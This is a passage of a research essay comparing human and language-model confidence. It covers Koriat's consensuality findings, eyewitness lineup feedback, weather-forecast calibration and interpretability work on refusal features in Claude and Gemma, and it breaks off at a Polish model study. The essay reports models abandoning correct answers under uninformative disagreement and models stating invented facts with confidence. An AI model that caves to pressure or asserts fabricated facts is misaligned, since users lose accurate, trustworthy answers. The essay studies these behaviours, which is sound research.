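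Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, attributes this result to people guessing better than chance, which meant that the right translation was usually also the popular one. Their confidence could therefore have reflected a translation's appeal rather than its truth. In 1976 he separated appeal from truth by including many pairs that most people get wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident in the wrong translation than in the right one. On pairs with no clear favourite, confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

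### Popular answers, right or wrong

Nobody in those experiments could know the right translation, but people taking a quiz can draw on real knowledge. In the 2008 study, 41 people answered 105 general knowledge questions with two options each, such as whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, and rated their chance of being right from 50% to 100%. Koriat again included many deceptive questions and found the same pattern. People were more confident when they chose the answer most others chose, whether it was right or wrong.

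People who chose the more popular answer to a question were 70.9% confident on average, compared with 64.6% for those who chose the less popular one. The gap reached about 20 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. It remained after Koriat adjusted for each person's average confidence, so it did not arise simply because people who choose popular answers are more confident in general. It also appeared among both more and less knowledgeable people.

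Memory for sentences can go wrong in the same way. People who have read that an absent-minded professor didn't have his car keys may remember reading that he forgot them. In a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Sampaio, people judged whether they had seen particular sentences before. They were right about 71% of the ordinary sentences and 31% of those designed to mislead. They rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. For ordinary sentences, their average confidence was higher when they were right (5.4) than when they were wrong (4.8), but for misleading sentences it was higher when they were wrong (5.8) than when they were right (5.0).

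### A small sample of considerations

Koriat's 2012 self-consistency model explains these results for any choice between two options. A question brings to mind considerations, such as reasons, images or vague associations, from a pool that people with similar experience largely share. Someone asked which of two cities is larger might think of one city's famous football team, then remember that the other is a state capital. She samples only a few considerations, each favours one option, and all count equally. She picks the option that most of them favour, and the more they agree, the more confident she is.

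Koriat's index of agreement is 1 − √(*p̂q̂*), where *p̂* is the share of sampled considerations that favour one option and *q̂* the share that favour the other. The square root is the standard deviation of the sample if each consideration is scored 0 or 1, so the index rises as the sample becomes less divided. It ranges from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.

Suppose she samples seven considerations, each with a 0.7 probability of favouring the right answer. Seven is Koriat's rough figure. People he asked to list their reasons gave about three per question, but he assumed they could not put many of their considerations into words.

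| Considerations favouring the chosen answer | Agreement | Koriat's index | Chance that the right answer wins this way | Chance that the wrong answer wins this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 57% | 0.51 | 22.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 0.55 | 31.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 of 7 | 86% | 0.65 | 24.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 of 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 8.2% | 0.02% |

Most of her considerations favor the right answer 87% of the time. Average agreement is about 0.74 when they do and 0.61 when most favor the wrong answer, so she is usually more confident when she is right. If her considerations split four to three, she has a 70% chance of being right, and if all seven agree, the chance is 99.7%. Over many questions of this kind, her level of agreement would distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79.

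If the probability is instead 0.3, as for a deceptive question, the last two columns of the table swap. She is wrong 87% of the time, but her average confidence is unchanged. The more her considerations agree, the more likely she is to be wrong, and when all seven agree, she is wrong 99.7% of the time. AUROC falls to 0.21, and on an equal mix of the two kinds of question it would be 0.5, which is chance. She cannot tell which kind of question she is facing, because she has only the sample to go on.

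On both kinds of question, however, her confidence predicts whether she would give the same answer again. The answer that the pool favours has an 87% chance of being chosen next time, compared with 13% for the other answer, and she is more confident when she has chosen the favoured one. Koriat (2024), in *Subjective Confidence as a Monitor of the Replicability of the Response*, argues that confidence monitors how reliable a choice is and not, at least directly, how accurate it is. Reliable here means consistent, as a bathroom scale is when it always reads five kilos too heavy.

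Other theories also predict that people will be more confident on questions where most of them agree, as Koriat acknowledges. His model makes the more distinctive prediction that someone who picks the unpopular answer to a question will be less confident than someone who picks the popular one, because picking the unpopular answer requires an unusual sample, and unusual samples tend to be divided. The quiz data fit this prediction. But nobody can observe the samples, and the model assumes equal weights and random draws for simplicity.

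### Speed, exposure and repetition

Koriat proposes that people can sense how well their considerations agree, without counting them, from how quickly they reach a decision. Someone whose considerations all favour the same option can stop early. For example, a person who stops as soon as three considerations in a row favour the same option will need 3.7 considerations on average if each has a 90% chance of favouring one particular option, and seven if the chance is 50%. In the 2008 study, people did reach popular answers faster than unpopular ones, and they chose the popular answers more consistently when they answered the same questions again.

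Speed is usually a reasonable guide to accuracy, since right answers tend to come faster than wrong ones, but it can mislead. In a 1993 study, Kelley and Lindsay showed people possible answers before a general knowledge test, some of them right and others related but wrong. Answers that people had already seen came to mind faster during the test, and people were more confident in them, whether or not they were right.

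People's confidence in an answer can also depend on the questions that came before it, even though the difficulty of those questions doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes two experiments by Pansky and Goldsmith in which confidence seemed to depend on how easily an answer came compared with the answers to earlier questions in the same test.

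Answering a question repeatedly also raises confidence. In one experiment, 84 people answered 48 general knowledge questions, half of them once and half three times, without learning whether they were right. They then answered all 48 again and rated their confidence. Their confidence was a little under half a standard deviation higher on the questions they had earlier answered three times, although they got only about a quarter of the questions right and repetition did not improve their accuracy. The effect was similar when the final test came 48 hours later.

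People also answered the repeated questions faster, but when the experimenters analysed speed and repetition together, the extra confidence was associated with having given the same answer before, and speed explained none of it. This was not the analysis they had preregistered, and it is correlational, so it weakens the speed explanation but doesn't rule it out. If this is right, people treat agreement with their own earlier answer as support, even though an earlier guess is no evidence for a later one when both come from the same memory. They treat agreement among considerations within a single decision in much the same way.

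### Fonts that are hard to read

The best-known evidence that confidence changes with anything that makes thinking feel easy or hard has not held up. In 2007, Alter and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Students who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 of the three on average, against 1.90 for those with an ordinary font. Alter and colleagues proposed that the first group mistook the difficulty of reading the font for difficulty in the problems and therefore thought harder.

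Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it. Across 7,367 participants, the average score was 1.42 with the difficult font and 1.43 with the ordinary one. The original effect came entirely from one problem, which only 4 of the 20 students given the ordinary font solved. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the original comparison group probably did unusually badly.

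Alter and colleagues also reported that a difficult font improved people's reasoning about syllogisms. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that the large Many Labs 2 project failed to reproduce this result in 2018. The difficult font had an advantage of 0.64 standard deviations in the original study and a disadvantage of 0.03 in the replication.

These replications measured how well people reasoned, which is only indirect evidence of how confident they felt. Thompson and colleagues studied confidence itself in 2013, and Meyer and colleagues cite them as finding that difficult fonts did not reduce it. In the same experiments, people felt more strongly that an answer was right when it had come to them quickly. The ease of producing an answer is therefore a much better supported cue to confidence than the ease of reading the question.

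### Asking a model the same question many times

Steyvers and Peters observe that sampling agreement, which computer scientists developed independently, resembles Koriat's model. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect errors by language models. This method refines the simple count of matching answers by grouping answers by meaning.

The researcher samples several answers to the same question, often ten. A second program compares them in pairs and groups two answers together if each implies the other. The probability of a group, *p*(*c*), is the share of the answers that fall into it. If the model's token probabilities are available, the researcher can instead add the probabilities of the answers in each group. Semantic entropy is −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*), summed over the groups. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread over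 more meanings.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" twice and "Sydney" once. Comparing the exact wording gives 40% agreement and an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 90% agreement and an entropy of 0.47 bits, which describes how undecided the model is much better.

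Agreement and entropy can also differ. If five out of ten answers agree, agreement is 50% whatever the other five are. Entropy is 1 bit if the other five are all the same second answer, and about 2.2 bits if they are five different answers.

Both measures work well when a model's wrong answers vary. A model that has never learned an obscure official's date of birth may produce a different date each time, and this variation indicates that its answers are unreliable. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect such errors, which they call confabulations. If the model has instead learned a mistake, for example because the mistake is common in its training text, it may write "Sydney" ten times out of ten. Agreement is then 100% and entropy is zero, just as they would be for a correct answer the model knows well. Taking a hundred samples would only measure the same preference more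 precisely. The same problem occurs with Koriat's deceptive questions, where a larger sample from a misleading pool makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

### Teaching a small model to report its own success rate

Repeated sampling is slow and expensive, and ordinary users see only one answer. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) therefore tried to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state in a single answer the confidence indicated by agreement among ten samples. Before training, the model answered only 57.2% of trivia questions correctly but stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance.

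He had the model answer each of 2,000 training questions ten times, counted the right answers and turned the count into a confidence level. Ten right answers became 95%, and none became 5%. He then trained the model to give its most common answer to each question together with that level. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the levels measure how often the model was right, which requires an answer key, and not how often its answers agreed. A model that incorrectly answered "Sydney" all ten times would have 100% agreement and a training target of 5%.

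Cacioli's preregistered version failed. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, he had kept only the 1,107 questions on which its most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by more than seven points, and the preregistered rules required him to stop.

He then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, including the 729 that the model had got wrong all ten times. On new trivia questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose to 0.774. The model now almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77.1% of those it rated at 95%, so its confidence was sensitive but badly calibrated. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence levels stayed at chance, so the improvement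 did not come merely from practice in writing percentages.

The experiment covers one small model and one training run, and the successful version still needs a registered replication. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell again, to 49.7%, so the training changed the model's answers as well as its confidence in them. On a multiple-choice exam in other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli also warns that the model may have learned to recognize the kinds of question it often gets wrong, without estimating anything about a particular answer.

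Cacioli reports that the ten-sample signal, which is again the number of *right* answers out of ten, separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. This is unsurprising, because a model that answers a question correctly ten times out of ten is likely to do so again. Agreement measured without an answer key would score worse to the extent that the model repeated the same wrong answer, and the paper does not give a figure for that.

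### How far the parallel goes

For both people and language models, confidence that comes from agreement among candidate answers measures how stable an answer is. It tracks accuracy only where the stable answers are mostly right. Human and model confidence should therefore succeed or fail at tracking accuracy for the same kind of reason, though not necessarily on the same questions. This comparison does not support the idea that human confidence is more firmly connected to truth.

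The arithmetic is similar for people and models, but the sampling processes differ more. In Koriat's account, a person samples considerations while reaching a single answer, whereas a researcher samples a model's finished answers from outside. A model that answers once has no record of the other answers it might have given. It may still have related information, because when an answer is a single token, its token probability is the frequency with which the model would produce it under plain sampling. Cacioli also found information about correctness in Gemma's internal activity before any confidence training. A simple classifier that read this activity predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on which part of the network it used. The model's stated confidence conveyed almost none of this information.

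Irrelevant influences affect both human and model confidence, which matters for the relevance test. Prior exposure to a wrong answer raises a person's confidence in it. For a model, the researcher can raise agreement by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.7 and its only rival 0.3, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises expected agreement from 70% to 84% without changing the model's knowledge. When there are only two possible answers, changing the temperature doesn't change how questions rank by expected agreement, so it distorts calibration much more than sensitivity. Exposure to particular wrong answers harms sensitivity more, because it raises confidence only in those answers.

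Sampling agreement cannot show that a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks, because anyone who can question the model can compute it. People's considerations are private, but their confidence partly reflects what everyone else thinks, so an outsider with a poll of other people's answers could predict some of it. On Koriat's quiz questions, average confidence had a correlation of about 0.5 with the share of people who chose the popular answer. Koriat's experiments did not test whether people can predict their own accuracy better than such an outsider can.

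People and models differ more clearly in how they respond to correction. Butterfield and Metcalfe found in 2001 that people who learn an answer was wrong are more likely to remember the right one later if they had been confident in their error. Some of these errors return after a week, however. People also grow more confident when they merely hear the same question again, which gives them no new information. A model that starts each sample in a fresh conversation doesn't make that mistake, because it keeps no memory of its earlier answers. For the same reason, it can't learn from being wrong unless someone puts the correction into the prompt or trains the model further, as Cacioli did with his answer key.

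## How feedback from others changes confidence: eyewitnesses and language models

Quattrociocchi and his co-authors argue that human judgment stays grounded because the world, other people and institutions contradict it when it is wrong. Criminal investigations are a good test of this, because the police may tell a witness whether she picked their suspect. Psychologists have measured witnesses' confidence before and after such feedback.

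In a typical photo lineup, the witness sees a photo of the suspect and at least five photos of *fillers*, people who look similar but whom the police know to be innocent. She can pick the suspect, pick a filler or say that the culprit isn't there. Fillers help to detect guessing, because someone who picks at random from a fair lineup of six will land on a filler five times out of six.

### Confidence at the first lineup

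Several US courts have told juries to give little weight to a witness's confidence, partly because early studies found only weak correlations between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that those correlations were misleading. A correlation can be low even when calibration is perfect, for example if nearly all witnesses report similar levels of confidence. They therefore calculated how often the suspect was guilty at each level of confidence, using data from earlier experiments in which people watched a mock crime and then saw a lineup with or without the culprit.

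In 15 experiments that used a confidence scale from 0 to 100, witnesses who picked the suspect with a confidence of 90 to 100 were right 97.1% of the time on average, and at least 94% of the time in every experiment. Those who picked the suspect with a confidence of 0 to 20 were right 63.7% of the time on average. Random picking would have been right about 50% of the time, because about half the lineups contained the culprit.

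The fillers account for part of the 97%. Suppose 100 very confident witnesses each pick someone, and 85 pick the culprit while 15 pick someone from a lineup of six without the culprit. If those 15 mistakes are spread evenly, only 2.5 land on the innocent suspect. The police can discard the other 12.5, which are picks of fillers, so 85 of the remaining 87.5 identifications are right, or 97%. The witnesses themselves are right 85% of the time, as highly confident witnesses were in a 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells. Among the least confident witnesses in that experiment, 27% were right. Even with picks of fillers counted as errors, confidence in the 15 experiments was almost perfectly calibrated on average. Witnesses who picked someone therefore pass the accuracy test, but those who said that the culprit was absent were much poorer judges of whether they were right.

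Accuracy is harder to measure in real cases because nobody knows for certain who is guilty. In a study of 348 lineups by the Houston police, witnesses made 72 highly confident identifications of suspects and 17 of fillers. With five fillers to every suspect, 17 identifications of fillers imply about three of innocent suspects. That would make about 69 of the 72 suspect identifications correct, or 96%.

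Wixted and Wells apply their conclusion only to a witness's first lineup, and only if that lineup meets five conditions. In *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) used a 2011 survey of 619 US police agencies to estimate how often real lineups meet these conditions.

| Condition | What it guards against | How often US police met it |
|---|---|---|
| The lineup has only one suspect | Guesses that cannot land on a filler | 69% of agencies |
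| The suspect does not stand out | Picking the only person who fits the description | No figure |
| The police warn that the culprit may be absent | Feeling obliged to pick someone | 84% of agencies |
| The officer running the lineup does not know who the suspect is | Hints and comments | About 31% of the time |
| The witness states her confidence immediately | Changes caused by later events | Recorded for 76% of identifications |

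These figures are old, and several states have since required lineups in which the officer doesn't know who the suspect is. But police knowledge of the research remains patchy. In a 2020 survey, reported in *2025 Nationwide Survey of Eyewitness Identification Practices Among Law Enforcement Agencies* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025), more than half of the respondents did not know that a witness's initial confidence strongly predicts accuracy.

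The accuracy of highly confident witnesses depends heavily on whether the lineup meets the conditions. In one experiment, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time in fair lineups and 80% of the time in lineups where the innocent suspect stood out. In another, the culprit had a distinctive feature, such as a black eye, and accuracy at high confidence was about 86% when the lineup was fair and 66% when only the suspect had the feature. Resemblance to the culprit is a relevant cue, but the witness can't know that the police have chosen fillers who make the suspect's resemblance seem stronger than it is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* reports a reply from three other psychologists, who note that confidence can still be informative when a lineup doesn't meet the conditions.

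Accuracy also depends on how many suspects are guilty. Wixted and Wells cite an estimate that 35% of the Houston lineups contained the culprit. Using one set of laboratory data, they calculate that at that rate, highly confident identifications would be right about 90% of the time and unconfident ones 63%.

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) accept that initial confidence has some value but object to treating it as decisive, because a witness may already have seen the suspect's photo in a newspaper or on Facebook before the first lineup. They also dispute the claim that witnesses in cases later overturned by DNA evidence were mostly unsure at first. Garrett had trial records for 161 such cases. Witnesses in 34 of them testified that they had initially been uncertain, but police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four, so the witnesses'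 initial confidence is unknown in most of the cases.

Their criticism also bears on self-information. Wixted and Wells argue that low initial confidence should outweigh good lighting, a long look at the culprit and other favourable conditions, because it can be a sign that the suspect matched the witness's memory poorly. Confidence would then provide information that an outsider who knew only the conditions would lack. But Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which combining confidence with the speed of the decision and the witness's general ability to recognize faces predicted accuracy better than confidence alone. People who were poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. An outsider who also measured decision speed and face recognition ability could therefore improve on the witness's own judgment.

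### "Good, you identified the suspect"

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield tested what happens when someone tells a mistaken witness that she was right. Their participants watched a security video and tried to identify the gunman from a set of photos that did not include him. All 352 participants, across two experiments, picked an innocent person. The experimenters then told some of them that they had identified the suspect, told others that the suspect was someone else, and gave the rest no feedback. Afterwards the participants reported how certain they had been when they chose, how well they had seen the gunman, and how quickly they had made their choice.

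Participants who were told that they had picked the suspect remembered being more certain and having a better view than those who were told nothing. Participants who denied that the comment had influenced them showed the same effect as those who admitted it. In the second experiment, some participants stated their certainty before any feedback. The comment had less influence on them, but it still strongly affected some of their answers.

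A 2006 meta-analysis by Amy Douglass and Nancy Steblay pooled 20 tests with more than 2,400 participants. It found that feedback had large effects on witnesses' memory of how certain they had been, how good their view was and how much attention they paid. The effects were smaller on more objective matters, such as how long the culprit had been in view. A larger meta-analysis in 2014, which Wixted and Wells cite, found that confirming feedback raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. With a shift of that size, the average mistaken witness who received feedback would be more confident than roughly 84% of those who did not. Feedback has a smaller effect on witnesses who picked the right person, so it narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong identifications and reduces sensitivity as well as calibration.

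The US National Science Foundation (NSF) describes experiments in which the effect was as strong when the feedback came 48 hours later. The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* reports a study in which 134 witnesses to real crimes in the United Kingdom were questioned before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler. The news affected their answers.

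Jennifer Thompson's identification of Ronald Cotton shows how serious the consequences of feedback can be. She hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photos before saying, "I think this is the guy." The police then encouraged her, and she identified Cotton confidently at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been "completely confident" when she first identified him.

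It can be rational for a witness to become more confident after hearing that she picked the suspect. If the police have independent evidence against him, their suspicion is a reason to think she was right. But it is often a weak reason. In a study of 306 lineups in northern California, the police had no other evidence against the suspect in 40% of cases and minimal evidence in another 30%. Evidence about the suspect also can't change how certain the witness was at the lineup or how well she saw the culprit's face. Witnesses who revise those reports after feedback fail both the relevance test and the correction test. They also lose some of their self-information, because anyone who watches a recording of the lineup can then judge their original confidence better than they can remember it.

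Feedback can affect witnesses' confidence without anyone noticing. In a 2001 experiment, Garrioch and Brimacombe gave people a script for running a lineup and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was not in the lineup. Witnesses who picked the person their administrator expected were much more confident than witnesses whose administrators had no expectations. Every administrator denied giving feedback, and 95% of the witnesses believed they had received none.

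### Feedback from the weather

Weather forecasters get much better feedback. The US Weather Bureau began issuing chances of rain nationwide in 1965. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that forecasters' probabilities were very well calibrated.

Several features of weather forecasting probably help. Forecasters make similar judgments every day, express them as numbers, and soon find out whether it rained, even when they were unsure. The rain does not depend on what they predicted. A witness usually views one lineup for a crime and may never learn for certain whether she was right, and any feedback she gets comes from people who already have a suspect in mind.

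Weather services also score forecasters in a way that rewards honesty. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30% and says 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 50% to seem cautious, it rises to 0.25, and if she rules out rain, it rises to 0.30.

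The score also rewards sensitivity. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella, and her average penalty is 0.21. Another forecaster says 0% on half the days, and it never rains on those days. She says 60% on the other half, and it rains on 60% of them. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average penalty is 0.12.

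Murphy and Winkler did not randomly assign forecasters to receive or go without feedback, so their results cannot show how much each feature of the forecasters' work contributes to their calibration. Forecasters also consult computer predictions and records of past weather, so their success does not depend on their judgment alone. Still, their record is good evidence that people can become well calibrated when they regularly see how their estimates compare with outcomes.

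### Models that can see their own answers

In an ordinary chat, a model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested what difference this makes. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

The researchers asked each model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told the model that an adviser, described as another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same answer or the other one, or they withheld the adviser's answer. The model could see its own first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". They had invented the adviser, which let them give every kind of advice on every question.

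Their main model was Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of conditions. They measured its confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, after rescaling them to fit its accuracy on 40,000 other questions. The rescaled confidence had an ECE of 0.09 and an AUROC of 0.88, so the model's initial confidence was a good guide to which answers were right. The model was less likely to change an answer when its initial confidence was higher, and more likely to follow advice from a more accurate adviser.

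But the model kept its first answer too often when it could see it. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser's answer was withheld, so that the model learned nothing new, it never changed a visible answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high. People also become more confident in answers they have given before, even without learning whether they were right.

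Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying with an easy task, in which the model had to pick the even one of two numbers. When they replaced its right answer with a wrong one, it changed the answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. They then returned to the latitude questions and told the model that the first answer had come from another model. Showing the answer now made no significant difference to how often the model changed it. The extra confidence therefore seems to depend on the label "your original answer", which adds no evidence about a city's latitude. Relying on that label is a failure on relevance, and the result doesn't support the idea that the model was using private information about how it had reached its answer.

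### Advice that disagrees

The researchers compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model's initial confidence is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees. The model's confidence in its first answer should become *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]. If the model is 80% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate, confidence should fall to 63%, and the model should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that the model and adviser make independent errors, even though the researchers told the model that the adviser had the same training data.

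When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser who disagrees | An ideal observer switches if its initial confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its initial confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No reason to switch | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The model failed the correction test most clearly in the first row. The researchers had told it that 50% accuracy was random chance, so disagreement from an adviser with that accuracy carried no information. Yet this disagreement was usually enough to change an answer that the model had rated 75% likely to be right. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, disagreement moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only 1.10 times as far as it should have.

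Other models made similar mistakes, though not to the same extent.

| Model | Changed its answer after disagreement, first answer hidden | Changed its answer after disagreement, first answer visible | Response to disagreement, relative to the ideal (first answer hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | Not measured |

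A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, could not use the advice and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it. All five models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Zhuang (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, also found that models favoured their own earlier choices, but the bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and may be weaker in larger models.

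The two biases can partly cancel out. When the first answer was visible and the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was less than one percentage point from the ideal on average. Someone who tested it only in that condition might conclude that it weighed advice well. GPT-4o's confidence in the same condition was 25 points too low, because seeing its own answer did little to offset its overreaction to disagreement.

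Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. They did not test this, and models that were simply deferential would also respond too strongly to agreement, which the researchers did not find. People tend to err in the other direction. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (University of Milano-Bicocca, 2026) describes a study which found that people use good advice less than they should. Neither people nor these models come close to the ideal response to correction, and their errors need different remedies.

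### Which feedback improves confidence

Feedback improves confidence judgments when it depends on whether the answer was right. A weather forecaster gets this kind of feedback from seeing whether it rains. A detective's approval depends instead on whom the police suspect, and disagreement from an adviser who is right half the time is unrelated to whether the answer was right. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors are therefore right that the world can correct human judgment, but feedback from other people can also make it worse. The best lineup procedure guards against this by having a witness state her confidence before she hears other people's opinions. This supports Cabitza and Colombo's point that reliable human knowledge often depends on institutions as well as on individual judgment.

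For models, the closest counterpart to the forecaster's feedback is training against an answer key, which can include a penalty like the Brier score. Advice within a conversation is less dependable, because the model may give it too much weight and has no outcome to check it against. Someone who wants a second opinion from the same model can keep the first answer from influencing it by asking again in a new conversation. It also helps to leave out any doubts about the first answer, since they could influence the model much as an officer who knows who the suspect is could influence a witness at a lineup.

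## Familiar names and popular wrong answers in language models

When someone asks about an obscure person, a language model may invent a plausible fact and state it as certain, an error known as *hallucination*. People make a related mistake when familiar words in a question make them feel they know the answer. Researchers have found signals inside language models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and help determine whether the model answers or declines.

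### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for part of the model from 30 million *features*, components that are each active for a recognizable kind of content, such as mentions of Texas. They could then trace, for a given prompt, which features increased or reduced the activity of others as the model produced its answer.

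Haiku completed the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the text lacked the formatting that marks a conversation. It had no information about anyone of that name, but the guess was reasonable because such a sentence almost always ends with a sport in ordinary text. When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin. Its later training had taught it not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

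During that reply, features related to sport made Haiku more likely to name a sport. A stronger group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", made it more likely to apologize. Features that respond to any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" group directly, so refusal seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features also activate this group, and they seem to be active whenever a name appears, unless something suppresses them.

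A famous name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" features. Haiku then answered "Basketball".

The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name any. Several of the features that had suppressed refusal for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none were active for Batson. Haiku apparently answered because Karpathy's name was familiar enough, even though the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

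These traces describe the stand-in, so the researchers tested them by changing the activity of features in Haiku itself. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". Haiku eventually refused to answer the Karpathy question when they weakened the features substantially.

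Other interventions did not work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most effects required changes large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use at each step. The Karpathy error is a single case, so we can't infer from it how many hallucinations arise this way.

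### Steering refusals in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025). They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

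A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, and a *direction* is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Ferrando and colleagues found one direction that was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones, across all four entity types. For example, the direction for unknown entities was active for "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan", while the one for known entities was active for "12 Angry Men" and "Michael Jordan".

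They then used *steering*, adding a multiple of a direction to the model's internal state while it runs to see how its output changes. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it had previously made up answers to. Strengthening it could also make the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, although in one example it led the model to give a birth date for a player who doesn't exist.

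Steering with the "unknown" direction also affected recall by reducing how much later parts of the network attended to the name, which they must do to retrieve facts about it. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering also required a push about twice the size of the model's normal internal state.

The researchers found both directions in the version of Gemma trained only to predict text, and the same directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. Learning to predict text had therefore already produced a signal about what the model could recall, and chat training seems to have connected it to refusing. This is evidence against the claim by Quattrociocchi and his co-authors that a model's "I'm not sure" has no internal signal behind it. The signal was less strongly connected to what the model said about its own knowledge. When the researchers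 asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the fact

A signal that distinguishes known names from unknown ones may be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models who or what various athletes, cities, writers and musicians were. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

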